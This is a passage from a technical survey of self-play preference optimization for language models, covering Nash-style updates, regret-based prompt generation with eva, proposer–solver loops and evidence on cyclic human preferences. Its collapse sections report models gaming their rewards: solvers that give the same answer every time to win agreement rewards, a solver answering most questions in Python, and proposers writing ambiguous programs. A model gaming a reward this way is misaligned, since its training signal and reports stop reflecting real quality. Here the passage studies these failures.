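The main experiment trained Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds. A separate model scored how harmful its answers were, with lower scores for safer ones. On one dataset, the score fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after the three rounds. Training on the same prompts without self-play reached only −4.18, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the policy overfitting to a fixed opponent. Gains in general ability were small. Llama-3-8B's average on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 33.16 to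 33.95 over four rounds.

### Anticipating the next payoff

Multiplicative weights drifts because it replies to an opponent that is about to move. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by guessing the next payoffs, in a method they call optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO). Writing $r_t(y) = P(y\succ\pi_t)$, it keeps an auxiliary policy $\pi'_t$ next to the policy it plays:

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r_{t-1}(y)}, \qquad \pi'_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r_t(y)}.$$

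The played policy counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next payoffs. If the policy changes slowly, the forecast is nearly right, and the errors cancel in the proof. The duality gap of the average policy then shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. This holds in the original game, without a KL penalty toward a fixed reference.

The constant in the theorem looks wrong, though. It puts the gap below $4\sqrt D/T$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence that a policy can have from the starting one. Suppose the starting policy is uniform over $n$ responses, with $\ln n = 1{,}080$, as for texts of 100 tokens, and one response beats all the others. The theorem's step size is at most ½, so each round raises that response's log probability, relative to the rest, by about ¼. After 1,000 rounds the response is still so rare that an opponent who always gives it wins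 nearly every time, and the gap is close to 1. The printed bound, with $D = \ln n$, is 0.13. Cai and colleagues give $4\ln n/T$ for the average policy of the same update, which fits the example.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one Zhang and colleagues output. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier work had established that this update's last policy eventually converges, but can do so arbitrarily slowly, with no bound that holds for all games.

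In the experiments, the current model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a preference model picked the best and worst in a tournament. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO scored 48.6% to INPO's 44.2% with Llama-3-8B, and 42.8% to 35.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On Arena-Hard, INPO was slightly ahead with Llama, 37.0 to 36.4. Zhang and colleagues say the AlpacaEval results agree with their theory. But ONPO fits two policies to each round's data where INPO fits one, and it ran with $\eta$ between 67 and 200, far above the ½ that the theorem allows.

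Zhou and colleagues' extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) replaces the guess with a trial step. It first computes a provisional policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$, finds the payoffs against that, then returns to $\pi_t$ and uses them for the real step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1/2}(y) &\propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\pi_t)},\\
\pi_{t+1}(y) &\propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\pi_{t+1/2})}.
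\end{aligned}$$

The trial step helps even without a penalty. In the opening example, it produces a policy of 49.8% rock, 28.2% paper and 22.0% scissors. Against that policy, paper wins 63.9% of the time and scissors 39.2%. Updating the original policy with those win rates gives 48.6% rock, 28.8% paper and 22.5% scissors, and the KL divergence falls from 0.057 to 0.053.

In the regularized game, the last policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update, but $\eta$ can't exceed $1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. That limit is about 1/7 for a game with three moves and practically zero for texts, because $n$ is so large. Zhou and colleagues also show how to reach the original equilibrium to within a target gap $\varepsilon$. With a uniform reference and a penalty weight proportional to $\varepsilon$, this takes a number of updates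 roughly proportional to $n/\varepsilon$. A language model's reference is far from uniform, so this result doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning.

EGPO also avoids nested optimization, in which a few gradient steps only approximate each new policy and the errors build up. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each response, each half of EGPO's update equals a single gradient step on an IPO-style loss, provided that response pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses. Uniformly random texts are gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues approximate uniform sampling by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random.

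The EGPO experiments fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over a safety dataset and used a second Gemma-2-2B as the judge in both training and testing. EGPO's best two checkpoints won about 77% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73% for Nash-MD's and 70% to 72% for MPO's. Head to head, EGPO beat MPO only 51% to 53% of the time. The gap between two versions of Nash-MD was larger, since the 73% came from single gradient steps on the IPO-style loss and the library version of Nash-MD-PG won only 55% against the starting model.

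These results don't show intransitive preferences, because MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the starting model, which is a consistent ranking. Zhou and colleagues also interpret them as intransitive, because MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the starting model despite winning their direct comparison.

### Playing the average itself

Cai and colleagues took a shortcut in 2025. If the average of the policies converges, a player can simply play the running average, and then the last thing played is the average. The difficulty is that the learning algorithm needs the payoffs against its opponent's raw policies, which nobody plays any more. But the payoffs are linear, so the payoff vector against an average of policies is the average of the payoff vectors. Let $\bar u_t$ be the payoffs observed in round $t$ against the opponent's running average. The missing payoffs are then

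$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - \sum_{k<t} u_k,$$

and the player feeds these to the algorithm, which behaves exactly as if the raw policies were in play. With optimistic multiplicative weights inside, the last policy's gap in the original game is at most $4\ln n/T$.

The bound holds after every round. Cai and colleagues contrast this with methods like EGPO, which must fix the penalty weight for a chosen number of rounds or a chosen accuracy. They note that if only the final round matters, one could run any no-regret algorithm and output the average at the end.

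A running average takes one line of code when the policy is a table of probabilities. Averaging language models brings back the original problem, since the only ways to play the average are to keep all the models or to train a network to imitate their mixture. Averaging also fails in the regularized game, where the KL penalty makes the payoffs nonlinear.

The table lists the guarantees side by side, extending a comparison by Zhou and colleagues. All the guarantees assume exact updates in a tabular setting with $n$ responses.

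| Method | Game it solves | Which policy | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Original | Average | Gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last | KL of order $1/T$ | Opponent is a mixture with the reference |
| INPO | Regularized | Last | Order $1/T$ | Policy stays near the reference |
| RSPO | Regularized | Last | Converges, no rate given | Penalty curves strongly enough |
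| MPO, one stage | Regularized | Last | KL shrinks by $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ per update | $\eta \le \tau/L^2$ |
| MPO, all stages | Original | Last | Converges, no rate | Each stage gets solved |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Gap of order $1/T$ | $\eta \le ½$ |
| EGPO | Regularized | Last | KL shrinks by $1-\eta\tau$ per update | $\eta$ below about $1/(2n)$ |
| Cai and colleagues' reduction | Original | Last | Gap at most $4\ln n/T$ | Averages of policies are cheap |

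### When the payoffs come from samples

A developer gets judgments only for sampled responses, and those judgments are noisy. Zhou and colleagues allow for noise in their proof and find that EGPO converges at the same rate, but only down to an error floor of $4\sigma^2\ln(3n)/\tau$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors. For $\sigma = 0.01$, $\tau = 0.01$ and texts of 100 tokens, the floor is a KL divergence of about 43. The reference policy is never more than 50 from the regularized equilibrium at that $\tau$, so the guarantee is only slightly stronger than the bound that already holds for the reference policy.

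Cai and colleagues analyse the harder case in which each player learns only the payoff of the response it gave. In this case, the gap shrinks like $(n/T)^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a game as large as a language model's, $n^{1/5}$ alone is about $10^{94}$.

These bounds describe games in which the algorithm has to try every response. Sampling from the current model concentrates the effort on plausible text, but an excellent answer may be so rare under the reference policy that the model never writes it and the judge never sees it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this can prevent convergence. It constructs a game in which INPO stays a constant distance from equilibrium, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as the number of samples is below about $\delta e^{1/(4\tau)}/4$. With $\delta = ½$, that is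 nine billion samples at $\tau = 0.01$ but only 18 at $\tau = 0.05$. The result therefore matters mainly for weak penalties, which are also the ones that bring the regularized equilibrium close to the original.

The proposed remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), also samples from an explorer policy, an opponent chosen because the existing comparisons give little information about it. An added term rewards the policy for keeping its own recent samples likely, which stabilizes the updates. The resulting bound no longer grows exponentially in $1/\tau$. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a simplified version beat the RLHF and Nash baselines on several benchmarks with the same amount of compute.

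Averaging over judges and opponents hides another kind of uncertainty. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of beating anything the opponent writes, while another always beats 60% of the opponent's answers and always loses to the rest. Both answers have the same value in the preference game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure from mathematical finance. One such measure averages only the worst fifth of outcomes across the opponent's answers, which would score the first answer at 0.6 and the second at 0.

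When both players are cautious in this way and discount their good outcomes, their payoffs no longer add up to a constant, and training might need two separate models instead of self-play. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model still suffices, because adding a constant to every outcome shifts these risk measures by the same constant, so both players face the same problem. An extragradient method like EGPO then converges linearly if the KL penalty weight is more than twice a quantity set by the risk measure. In their experiments, the cautious policies won more often on safety, including in categories of harm held out for testing, without a significant drop in overall win rate.

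### Rates for tables and three rounds of training

A method's convergence rate may not describe a fine-tuning run if the run is too short. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1$ takes about 22 updates per cycle. If each option beats the next two thirds of the time instead of every time, a cycle takes about 65 updates. MPO and RSPO ran for three or four rounds. At small step sizes, the cycling they are meant to prevent would barely have begun, so it is unlikely to explain why one method outscored another. SPPO and ONPO have nominal step sizes in the hundreds, but their training stops long before the policy has moved as far as such steps would take it.

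*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives the best argument that a few rounds could be enough. It measures how far the payoffs are from a difference of scores, using the smallest $\delta$ such that, for some score $f$, every win probability $P(y\succ y')$ is within $\delta$ of $\tfrac{1}{2} + f(y) - f(y')$. Its version of mirror descent on the regularized game removes a share of the remaining distance at every update, and with the right step size that share depends on $\delta/\tau$. Earlier bounds of this type used the largest payoff instead of $\delta$.

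Suppose $\tau = 0.01$ and three answers have Bradley-Terry scores one point apart, which gives win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. These win rates are nearly a difference of scores, with $\delta = 0.027$, and each update removes 12% of the distance. Replacing $\delta$ with the largest payoff in the same formula gives only 0.07%. For a three-way cycle with two-thirds majorities, $\delta$ is 0.167 and each update removes 0.36%.

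Koriyama and Liang also analyze the simplest iteration, in which the model repeatedly finds its best reply to itself while the penalty keeps the original reference model. When $\delta/\tau$ is small, the first step gives the RLHF solution whose reward is a response's average win rate against the reference model. The second step adds the main correction for whatever the scores miss, and later steps add only smaller terms. In a simulation with 20 invented responses, this two-step approximation nearly matched the equilibrium. Two or three rounds can therefore be enough, but this result applies when $\delta/\tau$ is small, where the equilibrium is already close to ordinary RLHF. That condition is also hard to meet. At $\tau = 0.01$, a difference of scores has to match the win probabilities to well within one percentage point, and even the Bradley-Terry example above fails this test.

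A direct test of convergence would be to train a new model only to beat the finished one, under the same preference model, and see whether it wins much more than half the time. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores don't measure this because they use a fixed opponent, and a policy could improve on both while becoming easier to exploit.

The full payoff table can be computed in one setting. If a model writes eight answers to a user's question and a preference model compares all 28 pairs, the result is an ordinary game with eight moves. Cai and colleagues' bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 after 84 updates, which take a fraction of a second, and the system can then draw its reply from the equilibrium. This requires eight times as much writing, plus the comparisons, for every question, and the quality of the equilibrium is limited by the eight answers and the preference model.

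Koriyama and Liang propose a different use of preferences after training. Their procedure samples a replacement for the current answer. The probability of each replacement is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of how strongly people prefer it to the current answer. In the familiar cycle of three consistent judges, a user who keeps asking until their favourite comes up needs three attempts on average under the Nash equilibrium, but two if each new attempt is the answer that most people prefer to the last one. If repeated indefinitely, the procedure converges to a distribution that generally differs from the equilibrium, although the two are nearly the same when scores explain most of the preferences.

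## From late 2024: Training a prompt writer against a responder

In all the games described so far, both players answer the same prompt, drawn from a fixed list. From late 2024, several groups had one player write prompts for the other to answer, with the prompts changing as the answering model improves. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, argue that a fixed list wastes training on prompts that teach the current model little, and that learning stops once the model has exhausted the list. Their method, eva, combines a changing set of prompts with preference losses such as DPO.

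### Alice and Bob

The idea comes from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice moves around, changes things and stops. Bob then has to undo the changes or, in worlds that can be reset, repeat them. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, Bob's reward is proportional to $-t_B$ and Alice's to $\max(0, t_B - t_A)$. Alice's own steps reduce her reward, so she does best by setting the simplest task that Bob can't yet complete.

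For small deterministic worlds, they argue that at an equilibrium Bob gets from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. If Bob were slower than necessary on some task, Alice could increase her reward by setting that task, and Bob could then increase his by doing it faster.

OpenAI applied the scheme to a simulated robot arm. In Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Alice rearranges objects on a table and Bob has to reproduce the arrangement. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds, with small adjustments for invalid goals. Every goal is achievable because Alice has just achieved it, and when Bob fails, he can learn by copying Alice's moves. Training on these goals alone produced a policy that could stack blocks and set a table, though it had never trained on those tasks.

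A written prompt comes with no such proof, since a model can easily write a question that has no answer.

### Regret instead of failure

If the prompt writer is rewarded more when the responder scores worse, unanswerable prompts earn it the most reward. The responder learns nothing from them because all its attempts score about equally badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with mazes, where a builder rewarded when the agent fails has an incentive to put the goal out of reach.

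*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows something similar in text. One 3-billion-parameter model was both prompt writer and responder, and the writer's basic reward was the negative of the responder's average score from a reward model. After 500 iterations, a sample prompt was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

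Dennis and colleagues instead reward the maze builder for regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the result the agent got. For prompts, with a score $r(x,y)$ for each response, this is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x,\pi) = \max_{y} r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The responder's regret is zero on an impossible task, because no policy could do better, and on a task it has already mastered. Regret is high only where the responder could improve. (In online learning, regret instead adds up losses over many rounds.) The minimax-regret policy has the smallest worst-case regret across tasks.

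Dennis and colleagues prove that this policy succeeds at every solvable task under three conditions. Every outcome must count as either a success or a failure, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread within either class, and some policy must succeed at every solvable task. A policy that succeeds at all of them can lose at most the spread within a class, while a policy that fails at even one loses at least the gap between the classes, which is larger.

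Answers to open-ended prompts range continuously from bad to good, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions. For essays and advice, the theorem motivates using regret but doesn't provide a guarantee.

### How eva chooses prompts

Regret depends on the best possible answer, which nobody knows. Dennis and colleagues estimated it by training a second agent and comparing its results with the first agent's. Ye and colleagues avoid a second model by sampling several answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the current one and scoring them with a reward model:

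$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i).$$

This is the version for training in rounds. When they train continuously, they subtract the average score instead of the lowest.

Here are three invented prompts with six answers each, scored from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Scores of six answers | Average | Best minus worst | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 5% |
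| Find the bug in this program | 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 87.5% |
| Say what I dreamed last night | 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 7.5% |

A prompt writer rewarded for low scores would choose the question about the dream. Under the regret estimate, the debugging prompt ranks first by a wide margin because the model solves it only some of the time.

If all six attempts at the debugging problem had failed, the estimate would have made it look as hopeless as the dream question, even though a solution exists. The gap can also come from the reward model, if it scores equally good answers inconsistently. Researchers who generate simulated worlds also have trouble estimating regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains that regret has to be approximated when the optimal policy is unknown, and Mead, Lacerda and colleagues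 (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that the usual approximations fail to identify challenging levels.

The version of eva that trains in rounds begins with one ordinary round on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and then works as follows:

- It draws a quarter of the prompts, with probability proportional to the regret estimate.
- A language model rewrites each of them several times, for example by adding a constraint, requiring more steps of reasoning or moving to a related topic.
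- The next training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.
- The current model writes six answers to each prompt, and a reward model, ArmoRM-8B by default, picks the best and worst as a preference pair.
- The model trains on these pairs with any preference loss. Ye and colleagues tried DPO, SPPO, and SimPO and ORPO, two losses that need no reference policy.

Eva changes only the prompts in ordinary preference training, so it is easy to add to an existing pipeline. Ye and colleagues describe it as a game between a creator and a solver, but only the solver learns. The creator rewrites prompts using fixed instructions, and the paper leaves training it to future work. The setup notes list Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, among the models served for rewriting, so some prompts may not have come from the model in training.

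### What eva gained

The starting model was Gemma-2-9B-it, which scored 41.3 on Arena-Hard and 47.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. The table compares a second round of training on eva's prompts with a second round on 10,000 new, mostly human-written UltraFeedback prompts.

| Loss | Arena-Hard, round 1 | Round 2, eva | Round 2, human prompts | AlpacaEval, round 1 | Round 2, eva | Round 2, human prompts |
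|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 55.7 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 54.0 |

The generated prompts worked about as well as new human ones, or better, so eva can save the cost of collecting more human prompts. The gains over the first round are harder to interpret. With DPO, the Arena-Hard score rose by 8.5 points and the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 3.9, but the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.3. Answers on Arena-Hard were also 13% longer, so some of the gain there probably came from length.

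The comparison with human prompts also depends on an unstable baseline. With 10,000 new human prompts per round, DPO's Arena-Hard score rose from 51.6 to 59.8 and then 61.2. With 20,000, it fell from 53.2 to 47.0 and then 46.8. The eva runs were steadier, reaching between 59 and 63 in both settings. Ye and colleagues used one random seed and report no error bars.

Continuous training gives better evidence. Ye and colleagues used RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method, and let eva expand the 10,000 human prompts to 30,000 in total. This run scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard and 61.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. RLOO trained only on the 10,000 human prompts scored 52.6 and 54.2, and RLOO trained on 60,000 human prompts scored 62.7 and 62.9. The comparison with the 60,000-prompt run is more informative, since the eva run trained on three times as many prompts as the 10,000-prompt baseline.

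Further tests with DPO measured the parts of the method separately. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts raised the Arena-Hard score by 5.9 points to 57.5. Choosing prompts by estimated regret raised it to 60.1, a total gain of 8.5 points, while favouring those with the lowest estimated regret gave 52.3. Training again on the high-regret prompts without rewriting them gave 55.3. Most of the gain therefore came from having new, harder prompts, and the game added about 2.6 points.

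Even that contribution is uncertain. Choosing prompts by the variance of their scores gave 54.8, worse than choosing at random. For six scores with a gap of $g$ between best and worst, the variance lies between $g^2/12$ and $g^2/4$, so variance and gap should mostly favour the same prompts. However, Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between the two. If two rules this similar can differ by 5.3 points, some of the other differences may be noise between training runs.

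The prompts shifted toward maths and coding over the rounds, and eva raised the GPT-4 ratings in those MT-Bench categories. On GSM8K, whose answers can be checked, the DPO model's score fell from 24.6% to 24.3%.

### Attackers, programs and majority votes

Ye and colleagues contrast eva with a concurrent 2024 paper by Rui Zheng and others, *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, in which one model writes adversarial prompts and another learns to answer them. By their account, that work targets attacks instead of general alignment, can't use direct preference losses like DPO, and rewards the attacker for low-scoring answers without using regret. Rewarding low scores is more reasonable for attacks, because a harmful request usually has a good answer, which is a refusal. Unanswerable prompts are a bigger problem when the aim is general helpfulness.

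Later systems moved toward tasks whose answers can be checked. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. Absolute Zero has a model propose coding tasks and runs the code to verify them. R-Zero samples many answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, used both kinds of check. For arithmetic and algebra, a proposer wrote a question and a solver answered it four times. Each answer that matched the majority earned a reward of 1, and the proposer earned 1 unless all four answers agreed or all four differed. For coding, the proposer also wrote unit tests, and the solver's reward was the fraction of tests it passed. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A coding version of the model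 improved from 32% to 39% on programming problems. These are the best scores over 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they are biased upward.

Most of the gain came from practice on generated problems, as it did with eva, rather than from training the proposer. With a fixed proposer, the three scores were 93%, 56% and 34%, all within about two standard deviations of the scores with a trained proposer.

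Majority voting can also reinforce mistakes. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no way to correct errors the model makes consistently.

### When the loop collapses

*Survive or Collapse*, by Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), tests what keeps this kind of training stable. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs as the proposer and predicted their output as the solver. The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its 15 other attempts at the same program. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

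They also ran the experiment with and without a gate on the training pool. The gate admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Without it, any readable proposal got in. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. The table shows the fraction of test problems the model solved.

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Artificial language, gate on | Artificial language, gate off |
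|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Own claim | True output | not run | 0.006 | not run | 0.58 |
| Starting model | | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Every combination learned when the gate was on, including the one that never used the true output as a reward. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed, for two different reasons.

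A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts can get the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so once all 16 attempts agree, the comparison gives no training signal. Agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, so bad data received more reward than good data.

Solvers rewarded for matching the true output had a different problem. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how Python displays decimals, which made the supposedly correct answers meaningless. The artificial language has no such programs, and these solvers stayed near the starting model's score there without a gate. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without the gate, but this holds only in environments that permit ambiguous tasks.

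They also report that, paradoxically, when the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python runs collapsed faster with a proposer that knew the true outputs than with one that didn't. They suggest that the informed proposer's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer. The effect may not be general, because in the artificial language the same setup ended with a higher score with the informed proposer, 0.38 against 0.18.

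When the gate let in 5% of the invalid programs, test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got in, but only 0.004 at 40%. Starting with a strict gate and relaxing it to 5% after 150 steps also reduced accuracy, which was 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 for a gate that stayed strict.

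### When a preference model is the only judge

For essays, advice and most of what people ask chatbots, no program can act as the gate that filters out bad prompts. A reward model will score any answer to any prompt, including prompts that have no good answer, and the scores alone don't show which prompts to throw out. Pu and colleagues didn't test learned judges, so applying their result here is an inference. A frozen reward model doesn't reward agreement, which removes one cause of collapse. The other cause remains, because the writer can drift toward prompts that the judge scores unreliably. Selecting prompts by estimated regret could even speed up this drift, since erratic scoring looks like regret.

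In some of Kuba and colleagues' experiments, play degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python, whether or not that helped. To discourage this, they had the starting model rate each exchange on a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the request is clear, and added the rating to both players' rewards. When training continued from a model already trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the win rate against the original model rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the rating and fell to 40.0% without it.

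Chu and colleagues trained a challenger and a solver against a reward model, penalized repetitive tasks and kept the tasks whose answers varied most in score. With the judge frozen, the solver improved for about three iterations and then levelled off rather than collapsing. When they also trained the judge, the solver improved through all ten iterations and finished 4.4 points higher on open-ended benchmarks. Ten iterations were only 150 training steps for the solver, so longer runs might behave differently.

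Their judge learned from pairs of answers ranked by how each answer was produced. The method assumed that the solver's answer was better than the challenger's, and that an answer assembled from solved subproblems was better than one written in a single attempt. As an outside check, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the first assumption in 88% of cases at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second in only 21% of cases in the first iteration and in more than half from the fourth. Many of these pairs were therefore ranked wrongly early on, yet the full method still beat the version without them.

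The safeguards in eva are milder. It starts from human prompts, keeps a fifth of the originals, tells the rewriter to produce prompts that people could understand and answer, and runs for only a few rounds. Ye and colleagues recognize that the new prompts may move beyond what the reward model can judge and suggest retraining that model during the process.

### Which guarantees are lost

The symmetric preference game has a known value of ½, which can be used to test for equilibrium. The value of the game between a prompt writer and a responder is not known, so a score does not show how far either player is from equilibrium.

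Swamy and colleagues also used symmetry to prove that one learner can play both sides. Their proof requires both players to have the same set of moves and to earn the same payoff for the same move. Kuba and colleagues justify using a single model for both roles on the grounds that both players write text, but their game doesn't meet the payoff requirement, because one player earns reward when the other does badly.

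The convergence guarantee holds only in an idealized version of the game. If the writer's reward is exactly the regret that the responder tries to minimize, the game is still constant-sum, and two separate no-regret learners would approach an equilibrium on average. The writer in eva does not learn, and it works from an estimate of regret. With quality ratings and penalties for repetition, the players' rewards no longer add up to a constant, as both Kuba and colleagues and Chu and colleagues acknowledge.

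The equilibrium also means something different. In the tabular setting of the earlier proofs, where the responder can choose its answer to each prompt separately, giving the best answer to every prompt has zero regret whatever the writer does, so the solution is ordinary reward maximization. The writer matters only because a real network has limited capacity and training time, and the choice of prompts determines how the network uses them. Minimax regret directs them to the prompts with the highest regret, which users may rarely send.

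Regret also requires each response to have a score. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer to measure against. One could instead measure how far the win rate of the strongest reply to the responder's policy exceeds ½ on a given prompt. This gap is zero exactly when the responder is at the equilibrium of the symmetric game for that prompt, so it would extend the writer's game to cyclic preferences.

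## From 2025: Whether human preferences contain cycles that matter

Papers on the preference game usually justify it by arguing that people's preferences form cycles, that reward models cannot represent a cycle, and that the Nash equilibrium handles one well by spreading its probability over the answers involved. The argument also requires cycles strong enough to change what a model should write. The claim about reward models is simple arithmetic, but the others depend on evidence about people, which psychologists and voting theorists began collecting decades before anyone fine-tuned a language model.

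### Cycles in one person's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning five dollars. Each later gamble offered 25 cents less but one more chance in 24 of winning, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning four dollars. A partly shaded wheel showed the odds, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win, and students tended to choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious, and there they tended to choose the last, which completed a cycle. Tversky had picked eight students out of 18 because they showed this tendency in a trial session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can happen but not how common they are.

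Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They object to inferring a cyclic preference from how often someone chooses each option. A person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, may have a consistent ranking on every trial but change it between trials. If so, the three rates can add up to at most 2, as they can for a group of consistent judges. Rates of 75% for all three choices would add up to 2.25 and rule this out. The researchers found that changing rankings could explain the data from many of the studies, which psychologists had designed to provoke cycles.

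The choice between these explanations makes little difference for training a language model, because the preference function averages over judges and occasions and contains the same cycle either way. The limit on the size of the majorities matters more. If every judge has some ranking at each moment, the smallest majority in a three-way cycle is at most two thirds. The answer that loses by this majority beats the third answer, so a model that always gives it loses to any single rival at most two thirds of the time. A model that mixes answers according to the equilibrium loses at most half the time. Longer cycles allow larger majorities. If there are ten answers and ten equal groups of judges, and each group's ranking is shifted by one place from the last, every answer loses to some other answer 90% of the time.

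### Cycles in a group's majorities

Kenneth May found preference cycles in both individuals and a group in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. As a group, the students preferred the first to the second by 39 votes to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29.

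The group's cycle came from 17 students whose own choices were cyclic, all in the same direction as the group's. The other 45 preferred the second partner to the first by 23 to 22 and to the third by 40 to 5, so their majorities formed no cycle. This differs from the Condorcet paradox, in which people with consistent rankings produce cyclic majorities. The first partner is better than the second on two of the three qualities, as is the second than the third and the third than the first, so a student who counted qualities would choose in a cycle.

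Chatbot answers also differ in several qualities at once, such as accuracy, tone and length, so people could judge them in the same way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds widespread cycles of this kind in rankings of language models. For each exam subject, it treats three metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters choosing between each pair of models. It tries every triple from a set of six metrics and counts a subject as cyclic if any triple produces a cycle, so it overstates how often someone with fixed priorities would encounter one.

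Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious theoretical case for group cycles in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They require only that a reward model give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three answers is enough, because the answers in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves. If the majority prefers the third answer in the longer cycle to the first, the first three form a cycle. If it prefers the first, dropping the second answer leaves a shorter cycle, and the same check can be repeated.

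For three answers, they drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random and found cyclic majorities in about 6% of cases. Real populations need not be distributed like these random draws, so the rate among them may differ. They also cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found a real cycle in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

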